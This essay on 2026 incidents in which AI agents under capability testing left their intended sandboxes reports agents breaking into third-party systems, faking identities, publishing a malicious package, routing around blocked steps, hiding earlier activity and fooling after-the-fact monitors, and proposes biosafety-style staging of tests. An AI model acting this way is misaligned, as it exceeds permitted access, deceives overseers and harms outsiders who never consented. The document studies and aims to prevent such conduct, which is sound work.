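OpenAI could have found out much sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs of trouble, and OpenAI's own chronology supports this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert and responders traced the activity to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the package server. It made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

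On 26 May, more than six weeks before the July break-in, OpenAI's agents used exposed access tokens belonging to six Hugging Face users to create a repository on the platform during training. OpenAI has no evidence that the two incidents were connected.

In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). They happened during training and testing of unreleased models and included misuse of credentials and moving files online, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

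| Test | Intended boundary | Outsiders affected | What the agents took, changed or left | Who noticed, and how soon | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Open internet, with simulated networks as targets | GitHub, some of its users and an open-source maintainer | Fake identities, messages and a malicious code proposal | AISI, after about three days | Before AISI published its report, in GitHub's case |
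| Irregular's tests of Anthropic models, from January | No internet | Four organisations broken into, PyPI, and other systems that installed the package | Copied data, a deleted account, changed settings, a malicious package and a remote-control script | Anthropic, after up to three months for three incidents and about seven for the fourth | From 27 July; all by September |
| Irregular's tests of Google models, May | No internet | Three companies | Reportedly no data taken | Irregular told Google about two months later | By 18 September |
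| OpenAI, July | No internet except through a package server | Hugging Face, a Modal customer and holders of exposed accounts | Copied code and credentials, and private data in a public dataset | Hugging Face, within days; OpenAI, eight days after the intrusion began | 20 July, in Hugging Face's case |

Stricter intended boundaries did not lead to faster detection. AISI allowed the most contact and caught the problem in three days, whereas Anthropic and Google thought they had allowed none and took months. Testers who believe a test is sealed have little reason to check whether anything has left it. Google's incidents came to light only because OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's review, Anthropic told Irregular, and Irregular told the other developers.

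### Impossible tasks

In most of these cases, agents went outside the test after getting stuck. Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its intended target before it found the real company. The internal research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. In several of AISI's runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules.

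OpenAI found the same pattern on a larger scale in ExploitGym, a test made up of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents in different runs had found ways to exchange messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198.

Impossible tasks do not explain every case, because some of AISI's agents went out of scope even though they had what they needed to finish properly. But letting agents give up seems to help a good deal. Anthropic replayed the internal research model's run with an added instruction that let the model end a broken task without penalty. In every replay, it gave up within four turns of finding its target gone.

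Training may matter too. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises, some of which rewarded a model for accepting that it could not complete a task. The exercises seemed to make the model lazy, and employees found the version without them more usable. Anthropic now thinks dropping them was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

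### Anthropic's change of view

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not behave as its makers intend. It reasoned that the models had been misinformed about the internet, so they arguably had good reason to think the systems they attacked were part of the exercise. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models it examined, an internal research model, stopped on its own.

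By September Anthropic had changed its mind and attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it carry on, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It wrote that it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude said it believed.

The main evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the information that the original model had received during the incident, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. In the original run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such signs in only about 1% of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the real internet, but something about being in the middle of the task interfered.

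Anthropic then replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. One replayed part was the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. There, stronger signs that the situation was real increased how often the model wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of replays to 88%. It went ahead in roughly 45% of replays with either version of the evidence. This result is the most damaging to the July explanation, because if a false belief had been driving the model's behaviour, weakening that belief should have changed the behaviour.

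When Anthropic added a blunter line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time after three more turns of work. A written scope at the start of a run lasting hundreds of turns may therefore offer less protection than its wording suggests.

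Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged for it to take part. The model touched the company's system in about 69% of replays. That share fell to 23% when a notice on the system forbade access, and to zero with a firm note from the operator. None of the original prompts specified which systems were in scope, so a clearer prompt might well have prevented this incident.

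The replays also gave Anthropic less reason for the comfort it had taken in July. The internal research model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays that started from the moment it recognised a real company, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

These experiments have limits. Each replay keeps everything the model did before the replay's starting point, so some of the bad behaviour may continue what the model was doing in the original run. Anthropic also used other AI models to classify most of the results, and it trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak hints that Mythos 5 doubted its own story.

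The operational explanation still holds in one respect, since Anthropic still believes that none of this would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. But the September findings change how much a tester can expect from the model once isolation has failed. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

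### Replicating the behaviour

The incidents amounted to a handful of runs, so Anthropic also built new tests to see how often its models would behave the same way. In the main test, an AI model acting as auditor simulates a realistic internet around a hacking exercise that can only be solved by going outside its stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into a third party's system.

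Mythos 5 did at least one of these things in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Both improved greatly on Mythos 5 and did better than the older Opus 4.8 (39%), but they did worse than Opus 4.6 (21%) and Opus 4.7 (22%). Mythos 5 looks more like an outlier than part of a steady downward trend.

The auditor tries to draw out bad behaviour, and every task is impossible to solve within the rules. Nobody knows how often those conditions arise elsewhere, so the percentages don't estimate how often a model would harm outsiders in an ordinary test.

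A more serious problem is that the test's internet is simulated, so the newer models were right when they wrote that their surroundings were fake. They took severely harmful actions only after writing this. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of the runs where it caused severe harm. In the rest, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. A model that attacks what it correctly recognizes as a simulation hurts nobody, so some of the 31% and 33% may be harmless. But the agents in the real incidents had also written that they were in a simulation, or that their targets were part of the exercise. A simulated test can show what a model does when it believes this, but not how often the model would wrongly come to believe it on the real internet.

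Results also varied with the kind of test. When Anthropic gave models ordinary software tasks that they couldn't finish without probing the boundary of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face scenario, none of the production models attacked the simulated company. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked it in 38% of runs.

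### The arithmetic of rare events

Irregular puts the rate at fewer than one incident in 10,000 advanced simulations, which could still make an incident likely over many runs. If the rate is exactly one in 10,000 and runs go wrong independently of one another, the chance of at least one incident is 63% in 10,000 runs and 95% in 30,000. These figures come from the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the rate and k is the number of runs. Irregular works for several developers, so it could reach such totals fairly quickly. Its figure is an upper limit, so the true rate may be lower, but even at one in 100,000, there would be about a 10% chance of an incident in 10,000 runs.

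AISI's rate was far higher, with 10 bad runs in 122 (8.2%, or 820 per 10,000). If AISI's agents had gone wrong only once in 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing even one bad run among 122 would have been about 1.2%. The gap is much too large to be chance, but it doesn't mean AISI's tests were hundreds of times as dangerous as Irregular's, because the two organisations counted different things.

AISI calculated its rate from only the 122 runs of the evaluation in which the trouble occurred. Every run had open internet access, the challenge was hard, and some of the prompts were faulty. Irregular calculated its rate from a much larger pool of advanced simulations. AISI's rate would fall if it included all its uneventful tests, and Irregular's would presumably rise if it counted only the scenario with the unlucky company name.

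The numerators also differ. AISI staff reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and counted every out-of-scope action they found, including failed attempts. Irregular counted known incidents in a large set of records that already looked suspicious, because the models were supposed to be hacking something. It may have missed some incidents, as Anthropic at first missed the January case.

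The rate of bad runs at Anthropic depends heavily on the denominator. Its July review found six bad runs among 141,006 in which the model could have had internet access, or about one in 23,500. A later search covered 481 million transcripts, and the seven known bad runs come to about one in 69 million of those. The second figure is almost useless for judging the danger of a hacking test, because most of those transcripts came from other kinds of work. Even a count of only hacking runs gives a short exercise the same weight as a 34-hour one, though an agent has far more opportunities to go wrong in 34 hours.

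The formula's assumption that runs are independent is also doubtful. Four of Anthropic's seven bad runs hit the same company because they shared the same faulty scenario. At AISI and OpenAI, agents picked up what other agents had left for them. For a given average rate, such clustering makes the chance of at least one incident lower than the formula gives, but the incidents that do occur larger.

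A tester would need an incident rate of about one per million runs to bring the chance of an incident in 10,000 independent runs down to 1%. Demonstrating that rate by experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take around 3 million runs without an incident.

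## Does the comparison between agents and organisms hold?

Regulators of new organisms don't have 3 million uneventful trials to go on either. They make developers proceed in stages, so that each stage supplies evidence about the next. The case for treating some agent tests the same way is an argument from analogy:

1. Before testing, nobody knows how much harm a new organism could do.
2. Once it is in contact with the outside world, the harm may be hard to undo.
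3. The people it could harm have not agreed to take the risk.
4. For these reasons, developers should work in stages and show someone else their evidence before they loosen containment.
5. A capability test in which an agent can reach the open internet has the same three features, so it should go through similar stages.

Environmental law makes the points about uncertainty and lasting harm explicitly. Under Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective protection. Vengadesen, Abdul Aziz and Jones (2025), in *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation*, trace the Cartagena Protocol to this principle and complain that the principle has no settled definition. Some versions they list also put the burden of proof on the developer and call for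 public participation, which is closer to the point about consent.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google: evaluating a highly capable agent can itself be high-risk. A difference between agents and bacteria matters to the analogy only if it weakens or strengthens one of the reasons for staging.

### An earlier borrowing: AI Safety Levels

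Anthropic had already borrowed biosafety's laboratory levels in 2023, but not its release rules. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), which took effect that September, set out AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the American biosafety levels. Level 1 was for models that plainly could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at Level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to operate and copy themselves without people. Each level required stronger security and protections against misuse, and Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't meet these requirements.

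The policy noted one difference from biosafety. The highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, whereas the higher AI levels were for systems that nobody had built. This difference mattered a good deal, as Anthropic (2026) reported that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic also feared that no company could meet the highest levels alone.

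The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps the levels as names for protections already in use. For future models, Anthropic found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to describe the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

*Catching bugs*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, drew on a different part of biological regulation, the US Federal Select Agent Program, which requires laboratories that work with listed pathogens and toxins to register and accept inspections. Both borrowings from biology depend on knowing which models are dangerous. Distinguishing contained work from release avoids some of this difficulty, because a tester can find out whether an agent can reach the internet without knowing how capable it is. The tester does have to check, and Anthropic's own tests went wrong at that step.

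### How well can testers predict the hazard?

The objection that a new model is nothing like an unknown microbe was about half right for Claude Mythos 5. A critic might argue that the developer has tested the model's predecessors and chosen its tools, and that a hacking exercise is most likely to produce hacking. Anthropic regards the model's behaviour as a worse form of faults it had seen before, but its checks before release gave no warning of anything so severe. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its scope.

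Even gradual improvement in agents can make an old precaution inadequate, as AISI found when it gave stronger agents the internet access it had judged acceptable for weaker ones. In 2023, Anthropic compared AI development to a car industry in which any new model might spontaneously gain a dangerous power, but new abilities usually appear less abruptly than that.

Agents are also harder to learn about than crops. A plant changes little between a breeder's first and last trials, so evidence accumulates over the years. AI developers replace their models within months, and results from one model are a weaker guide to the next. A staged approach therefore has less evidence to build on, but this is a poor reason to be less careful.

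### Stopping a run and undoing it

An organism that escapes can multiply. If each individual leaves R surviving offspring on average, a population of N₀ becomes about N₀Rⁿ after n generations. With R = 1.1, a single founder has nearly 14,000 descendants in the hundredth generation, while with R = 0.9, a population of 14,000 has probably died out by then. The conditions on a confined field trial, which cover seeds and later seasons, amount to keeping R below 1.

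An agent in an ordinary test has no such number. It runs on the tester's or developer's computers and does nothing more once staff stop the run. This large difference makes most agent tests less dangerous than releasing an organism that can establish itself.

Stopping a run doesn't remove the accounts the agent created, the messages it sent or the code it published. At AISI, later agents reused what an earlier one had left, which is a crude kind of inheritance. These leftovers mostly dwindle rather than grow, so a tester who knows where they are can clean up many of them, but in 2026 testers often went months without knowing. Copied data is worse, because nobody can make it private again.

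Some software does reproduce. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disrupted thousands of computers on the early internet, apparently without intending any damage. Once it had spread, switching off the machine it started from would not have stopped it. No code from the 2026 incidents is known to have spread like this, but an agent that can write and publish working malware could presumably write a program that copies itself.

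An agent could also try to copy itself, but it would need its own weights, the very large files that make up the model. Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, success on half of a set of replication tasks triggered Level 3. In October 2024, Anthropic changed this trigger to a checkpoint for further testing because it had concluded that abilities at the original threshold did not justify Level 3 protections.

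### Bystanders on a hostile internet

The internet is already full of automated attacks, and criminals now use agents too. Smith (2025) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. If thousands of hostile programs try a company's login page every week, one more program from a safety test barely changes that company's risk.

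This argument is persuasive for a quick scan of a public website, but much less so for actions that are rare in background traffic, such as posing as several people to wear down one volunteer. Agents under test may also be more capable than anything the public can use, and they often run with their filters off. A laboratory that wanted to pour bacteria into a river that already contained some would still have to show that its own strain added nothing new, and staging is meant to produce that kind of evidence.

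Another objection is that computers have owners, so the law on unauthorised access may be enough. But fields also have owners, and lawmakers still chose to require approval before trials even though a farmer can sue a neighbour whose trial contaminates a crop. A lawsuit comes after the damage and depends on the victim noticing it, and the first two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The law on unauthorised access also may not cover an agent that sends a misleading message or opens a free account without breaking into anything.

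Consent is easier to get for an agent test than for a field trial of an organism. A tester can list the systems an agent may touch and ask their owners, but nobody can get the agreement of everyone downwind of a field.

### Instructions, and the search for a way out

A tester can tell an agent to stay within scope, which isn't possible with a bacterium. In Anthropic's replays, a firm note from the operator was enough to stop Claude Opus 4.7. Biosafety regulators already accept procedural controls as part of containment, and instructions to an agent could count as such a control.

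Prompt instructions are an unreliable way to contain an agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier read the prompt from the AISI test and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any. A reader's comment below the post quotes another line of the prompt, which told agents not to give up if their first approach failed. Schneier's reading is a little generous to the agent that proposed malicious code. When people challenged the proposal in public, that agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which is hard to explain by vague wording.

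Agents also look for another route when one is blocked. Mythos 5 needed an email address to publish its package. Registering one required a phone number, so the model looked for cryptocurrency and tried payment-service credentials to buy a number, according to Anthropic. When that failed, it switched to a free disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked.

Suppose a sandbox has 50 possible exits, each with an independent 1% chance of being faulty. Something that drifts to one exit at random gets out 1% of the time. An agent that can try all 50 gets out if any of them is faulty, which has a probability of 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Populations of microbes also search, in a sense, through mutation and natural selection, but they do it blindly and over generations.

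Unlike a microbe, an AI agent can also misjudge whether its surroundings are real. Anthropic's internal research model spent a long time testing its internet connection and concluded that it was using a replica of the entire internet. Such mistakes can spread to the safeguards. Anthropic found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning convinced them that everything was simulated. Its new live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

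### Regulating the method or the product

Critics of biosafety law argue that it regulates how developers make an organism instead of what the organism is like. The Regulatory Transparency Project's *We Need Smarter Regulation of Food and Agricultural Biotechnology* traces the problem to the early NIH guidelines, which restricted releases of recombinant organisms but had no similar blanket restrictions for organisms altered with radiation or chemicals. Tagliabue (2017), in *Product, not process!*, gives the example of crops that tolerate weedkillers. Breeders who produce this trait through induced mutation avoid the rules for genetically modified organisms (GMOs), while those who insert a gene for it face long risk analyses.

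In *A risk-based approach to the regulation of genetically engineered organisms* (2016), Conko, Kershen and colleagues argued that scrutiny should match risk, and that the cost of large field trials and other approvals keeps promising crops off the market. Vengadesen and colleagues cite an estimate that bringing a gene-edited crop, made by precisely altering existing genes, to market could cost about $24.5 million and take up to 14 years under GMO rules, compared with about $10.5 million and less than five years under the rules for conventional crops. In *Toward product-based regulation of crops* (2022), Gould, Amasino and colleagues call regulating crops by the method used to make them "no longer fit for purpose", though they allow that it once made some sense.

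Their opponents doubt that the choice is purely scientific. Jennifer Kuzma, a scholar of biotechnology policy, called the product-versus-process framing "neither logical nor scientific" in a *Nature* article excerpted by the Genetic Literacy Project, and argued that it reflects how much regulation people want. In *Regulating Genetic Engineering*, a reply to an article by Kershen and Miller, Millstone and colleagues (2015) objected that supporters of the technology seldom acknowledge cases in which nobody can estimate probabilities with confidence. Gelinsky and Hilbeck (2018) defended a ruling by the EU's highest court that kept newer gene-editing methods under GMO law.

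The EU has since moved some way towards the critics. Under rules adopted in June 2026, plants with a few changes that could have come from conventional breeding will count as conventional once they pass a check, while more heavily altered plants will stay under GMO law, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. The European Commission says the rules will apply from 17 July 2028. They cover only plants made with certain techniques, so how a plant is made still affects how it is regulated.

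A rule that covered every AI agent just because it is one would invite the same criticism. It would burden a harmless form-filling exercise and exempt an ordinary program that did more damage. It makes more sense to regulate runs by what they could do to outsiders. Millstone and colleagues' point about uncertainty still applies, though, because capability tests are meant to measure properties that nobody yet knows. But the tester does know before the run what the agent can reach and which safeguards are off, and a rule can be based on those facts.

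The complaint about delay applies more directly to agents. Irregular usually finishes its tests in three days, so a 90-day review, like the EU's for field trials, would take 30 times as long as the testing itself. If regulators delay a crop, farmers lose a benefit, but if they delay a test for dangerous abilities, a developer may release the model knowing less about it. Heavy containment can also leave developers knowing less about a model. *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes*, in The National CIO Review, points out that agents without connections or tools may not show the abilities that researchers need to find.

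### Drug trials, driverless cars and hired hackers

Drug developers also work in stages, usually starting with a few dozen people and moving on to hundreds and then often thousands. An ethics committee reviews each trial, participants give informed consent, and in many large trials an independent committee monitors the results and can recommend stopping early. Biosafety has little equivalent to this individual consent or monitoring during a trial. But the risks of a drug trial fall mainly on people who volunteered, whereas the strangers an agent reaches are more like people who live near a field where an organism is being tested.

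Permits for testing driverless cars deal with bystanders more directly than biosafety rules do, because pedestrians haven't agreed to take part. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and public deployment, and requires companies to show they can pay $5 million in damages. Biosafety has no equivalent of a driver who can take over within seconds, and its staged approvals don't centre on compensating victims. Road testing is a poorer guide to detecting harm, because an agent's break-in may go unnoticed, unlike most crashes.

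Penetration testing, in which a company hires specialists to attack its own systems, is the closest comparison in subject matter. Before the work starts, the two sides agree on rules of engagement, which set out the systems in scope, the permitted techniques and whom to call if something goes wrong. These rules account for the owner's permission and the boundaries between machines, which biosafety does not. However, they rely on professionals who understand them and could lose their careers by breaking them, and they do little for outsiders who never agreed to them.

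### What carries over

Biosafety is still the best guide to work that is supposed to have no contact with outsiders but might have it anyway. Its central test, whether specific measures limit contact with the outside, applies to agents with little change. The principle that the developer shouldn't be the only judge of those measures also applies, and it matters more when an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor. Agent developers should also have a duty to report accidents, because the victims may not know that anything happened.

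The fear of permanent spread applies only weakly to agent tests. A run that reads a few public pages and leaves nothing behind deserves lighter treatment than one that can publish code or write to strangers. Regulation by method and reviews lasting months should not be applied to agent tests. Biosafety containment standards are too weak for these tests, because laboratory barriers don't have to hold an organism that can try every way out.

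## Which agent tests are contained, which are confined and which are releases?

Biosafety law classifies work by the measures that stand between an organism and the outside world. A similar rule for agent tests would look at what stands between the agent and third parties, meaning people and organisations outside the test:

- A test is *contained* if barriers that someone has checked leave the agent no path to third parties.
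- A test is *confined* if the agent can reach outside systems only where their owners have agreed, or if something stops its outward actions before they take effect.
- A test is a *release* if the agent can act on people or systems that have not agreed, and nothing specific limits which ones.

This rule is a new adaptation of the biosafety definitions, not an established standard. Nobody seems to have published a similar three-way scheme for agents. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026), by Lu, a researcher at Australia's national science agency, comes closest. Its design puts an outer boundary around the sandbox to protect real systems even when testers relax the controls inside it, but it does not grade tests by how much contact they allow with outsiders.

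The confined category differs most from its biosafety counterpart because it can be based on the consent of the people affected, which a field trial cannot get from everyone nearby.

To state the rule more exactly, let R be every system and person the agent can reach during the test, T the tester's own equipment and staff, and C the outsiders who have agreed to take part. The test is contained if R ⊆ T, meaning that the agent can reach only what belongs to the tester. It is confined if R ⊆ T ∪ C, meaning that everything in R either belongs to the tester or has agreed. R includes whatever the agent can reach indirectly, so if a machine in C has an unguarded internet connection, R includes the whole internet. A test can also be confined by interception, which doesn't change R but stops the agent from altering anything in it that hasn't agreed.

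### Five facts that decide a case

Most tests can be classified by what the agent is able to reach. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) recommends that testers list an agent's tools, credentials and network exits, and try the exits before the run. Credentials matter because a working password can open a system that the tester never meant to include. Calling a test "sandboxed" doesn't show which category it belongs to. *BioAgent Bench* (2026), a set of biology data-analysis tasks, ran each agent in a "sandboxed folder" with internet access.

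It also matters whether the agent can only read outside systems or can write to them as well.

Some of an agent's effects persist after it is shut down. Lu points out that an agent may have delegated work to another agent, scheduled a task for later or started a program that acts when it stops receiving signals from the agent. In that last case, stopping the agent would trigger what the tester wanted to prevent. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which scores software that agents build, addresses a milder version of this problem. It halts the agent's container before starting the scoring environment, because a forgotten background process could otherwise reach that environment at an address the agent had already been using.

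Biosafety law treats whether an organism is contained and how dangerous it is as separate questions. That separation is hard to apply to AI agents, because a sandbox that holds a weak agent may not hold one that can discover new software flaws. An agent's capability therefore affects both whether a barrier is good enough and how much a release could hurt people. If the tester has switched off the model's safety filters, anyone judging either question should assume that the agent will use all its skill.

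The classification also depends on whether the tester can undo the test's effects. A tester can restore a simulated company from a saved copy in minutes. But as Lu notes, shutting an agent down may not reverse a change to another organisation's system or recall information that has already got out.

### Prompts and beliefs are not barriers

Telling an agent with an open connection to leave outsiders alone does not reduce R. The Australian Signals Directorate, a government cyber agency, warns in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Anthropic's replays support the warning, since a reminder to keep to the named systems lost much of its effect on Claude Mythos 5 within three turns. Instructions can supplement a barrier, but the barrier determines the test's class.

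The tester's belief that a sandbox is sealed counts for even less. Anthropic believed it about the Irregular tests, and Advanced Genetic Sciences believed that tree bark would hold its bacteria. The barrier has to be checked. In Lu's design, an independent verifier uses a separately recorded network trace, which the agent cannot alter, to check whether the barrier stopped a particular test connection. The verifier checks again if the environment changes in a way that could affect the barrier.

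Checking that a connection fails is far easier than predicting what an agent will do, because the tester doesn't need to understand how the agent plans to solve its task. But the check covers only the exits testers think to try, so "contained" can only mean that they looked properly for a way out and found none. The check would have exposed the open connection in the Irregular tests, but it would probably have missed the unknown flaw in OpenAI's package server.

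If nobody has checked the barrier, the sensible default is to treat the test as a release, much as EU law applies the stricter protection when a laboratory's risk class is in doubt. If a checked barrier later fails, the result is an accidental release from a contained test. The contact with outsiders in the Irregular tests was also accidental, but those tests had never qualified as contained.

### Sealed ranges and download channels

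A sealed cyber range is the clearest example of a contained test. The agent may attack anything it can find, because it all belongs to the tester. Even an unlucky choice of name, like the one that led several agents to target a real company, does no harm if no traffic can leave the range.

Lu suggests putting a simulated external system between the sandbox and the outer boundary. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox then reaches this decoy, and the testers can watch what it does next. They have to stop the run if the agent threatens the outer boundary or if they can no longer monitor it adequately.

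A test in which the agent can download software is still contained if the tester copies the packages beforehand and keeps the copy off the internet. But a server that fetches packages from a public registry whenever the agent requests them creates a path to the outside. OpenAI's July test had a server like this.

A test with a live channel is confined at best. The registry's owners have not agreed to take part in a hacking exercise, but they offer downloads to anyone, and a server that can only fetch packages does not let the agent change anything in the registry. The server is the weak point because it exchanges data with both the agent and the internet. A strong hacking agent is good at finding flaws in such software, so the tester would need solid evidence that the server can resist one. If the channel also accepts uploads, the test is a release, because the agent could publish a malicious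 package, as Mythos 5 did.

*BixBench3* (2026), a test of long computational biology projects, uses a wider channel. For up to 24 hours, agents can fetch what they like from a fixed list of package registries and similar sites. To use anything else, an agent submits a web address and a reason, and another AI model approves or rejects the request. To stop agents from finding the published answers, this second model rejects requests for the original papers and their processed data. It allows software, documentation and general reference data.

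This arrangement protects the score but not outsiders. A request that would annoy a website's operators or overload the site could presumably get through as long as it gave away no answers. Testers who already have a gate should therefore check what it was built to catch before counting it as confinement.

### Live websites and their copies

Many browsing benchmarks send agents to live websites to look things up. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists WebVoyager with 643 tasks on 15 sites and Online-Mind2Web with 300 tasks on 136 sites, and labels both benchmarks read-only.

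"Read-only" describes the tasks an agent is given, but its browser may still let it do more. An agent looking up a flight could also fill in the booking form, and if nothing prevents that, the test is a release. This is true even if the agents mostly read public pages, just as spraying a harmless bacterium on a field is a release. Calling a test a release doesn't settle how strict its review should be.

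Blocking everything except reading would make the test confined, but this is difficult on websites. A browser normally fetches pages with GET requests and submits information with other types, such as POST. A tester who blocked all the other types would probably stop many pages from working. Zhang and colleagues examined 177,687 non-GET requests that their agents sent before the final step of a task. About 57% went to trackers and advertisers, and another 41.5% were security checks or requests that used POST only to read data.

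ClawBench gives agents 153 errands across 144 live platforms. Each requires the agent to submit something, such as a food order, an appointment booking or a job application. For each errand, a person first went through the whole process and identified the final request, which would place the order or send the application. If an agent sends a matching request, software attached to the browser records it and blocks it before it reaches the site.

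The block worked for all 153 errands when people carried them out. There is less evidence from agents. In 1,224 runs across eight models, agents triggered the block 111 times, on 35 different errands, and never tested it on the other 118. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best but completed only a third of the errands, so better agents will rely on the block far more often.

Everything before the final request goes through to the live site. In one run, an agent created an account on the scheduling site Doodle before the block took effect. In another, an agent filled in roughly 40 screens for an invented customer on Insurify, an insurance comparison site. The agent reached a page of quotes, which suggests that the customer's details had reached the site in some form. Zhang and colleagues inspected the 464 earlier requests whose wording looked most like a commitment and found none that did anything irreversible.

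A more serious gap is that the block recognises only the expected request on the expected site. When agents couldn't get into one site, they sometimes tried another. For example, an Uber Eats order became a DoorDash order. Zhang and colleagues also mention a rental application on Zillow that became a contact message on viewit.ca, another rental site. But in their detailed account of one attempt at this task, the agent searches viewit.ca and sends nothing, so it is unclear whether any message was sent.

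Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and call their protection a "task-scoped safety envelope" rather than a guarantee about browsing in general. By the rule above, ClawBench is not quite confined, because it reliably stops the action the testers expected but nothing keeps the agent on the expected site.

Tests on self-hosted copies of websites, or on simulated sites, are contained if the host machines have no connection to outside networks. A test on a copy that still loads its pictures from the original site would not qualify. WebArena, for example, has 812 tasks on five sites that run on the tester's own machines. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), a method for training agents to use computers, restores each copied site's database from a read-only snapshot before every run, so orders placed or records deleted in one run don't affect the next. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) sets 1,800 tasks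 on ten simulated sites where the same action in the same situation always has the same result. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) also uses invented content, with 15,476 articles on 77 fictional websites.

Copies are also better for experiments in some respects. *WebHarbor* (2026), a collection of copied sites, notes that live sites are hard to experiment on because of changing content, bot detection and regional restrictions. But it also notes that commercial sites are too big to rebuild completely, and that a copy may look right while its search or booking system behaves wrongly. *WebAnything* (2026) builds copies automatically from real web addresses, which should save a lot of labour. Its software has to explore the live site to do so, so even a contained test can begin with some contact with the live site.

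Agents scored far lower on ClawBench than on WebArena, but the tasks differed as well as the sites, so the gap is only a rough guide to how much realism copies lose. Part of the gap comes from the sites' own defences. Of 26 failures by Sonnet 4.6 that Zhang and colleagues examined, eight involved barriers against bots. Under ClawBench's rules, an agent should try to get past such a barrier and fails if it can't. Some of the realism that copies lack is therefore the site owner's effort to keep agents out, and a tester who wants that realism can hardly assume that the owner would agree to the test.

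### A university network and an office shop

A test on real systems can still be confined if the owner agrees. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten security professionals and several AI agents attack the computer science networks of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines in 12 blocks of addresses. The better of two versions of ARTEMIS, the researchers' own agent system, found nine valid flaws and outscored nine of the ten professionals.

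A researcher watched the agents' sessions at all times and could stop an agent in three independent ways: killing its program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. A member of the university's IT staff also monitored the network. Nobody saw an agent leave the agreed scope.

This test counts as confined mainly because of the two observers. ARTEMIS could also search the web, and as far as Lin and colleagues describe it, the ban on touching other addresses was a line in the prompt. Having someone watch live who can cut the connection is a specific measure that limits contact, while an instruction is not. But an agent can send a request faster than anyone can react, so an observer is better at ending a stray attack than at preventing its first step. ARTEMIS also had up to eight sub-agents working at once, which is a lot for one person to follow.

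It is encouraging that no run went out of scope, but this is weak evidence. Lin and colleagues report only eight main agent runs, and in three of them the agent refused the task or stalled early. Even if each run independently had a 20% chance of going out of scope, which would be unacceptably high, all eight would stay in scope about one time in six.

An agent can stay on machines that are in scope and still affect people who never agreed to the test. For example, a flaw in one of the university's mail servers let anyone send properly signed email without a password. An agent could have used that server, which was in scope, to email someone outside the university.

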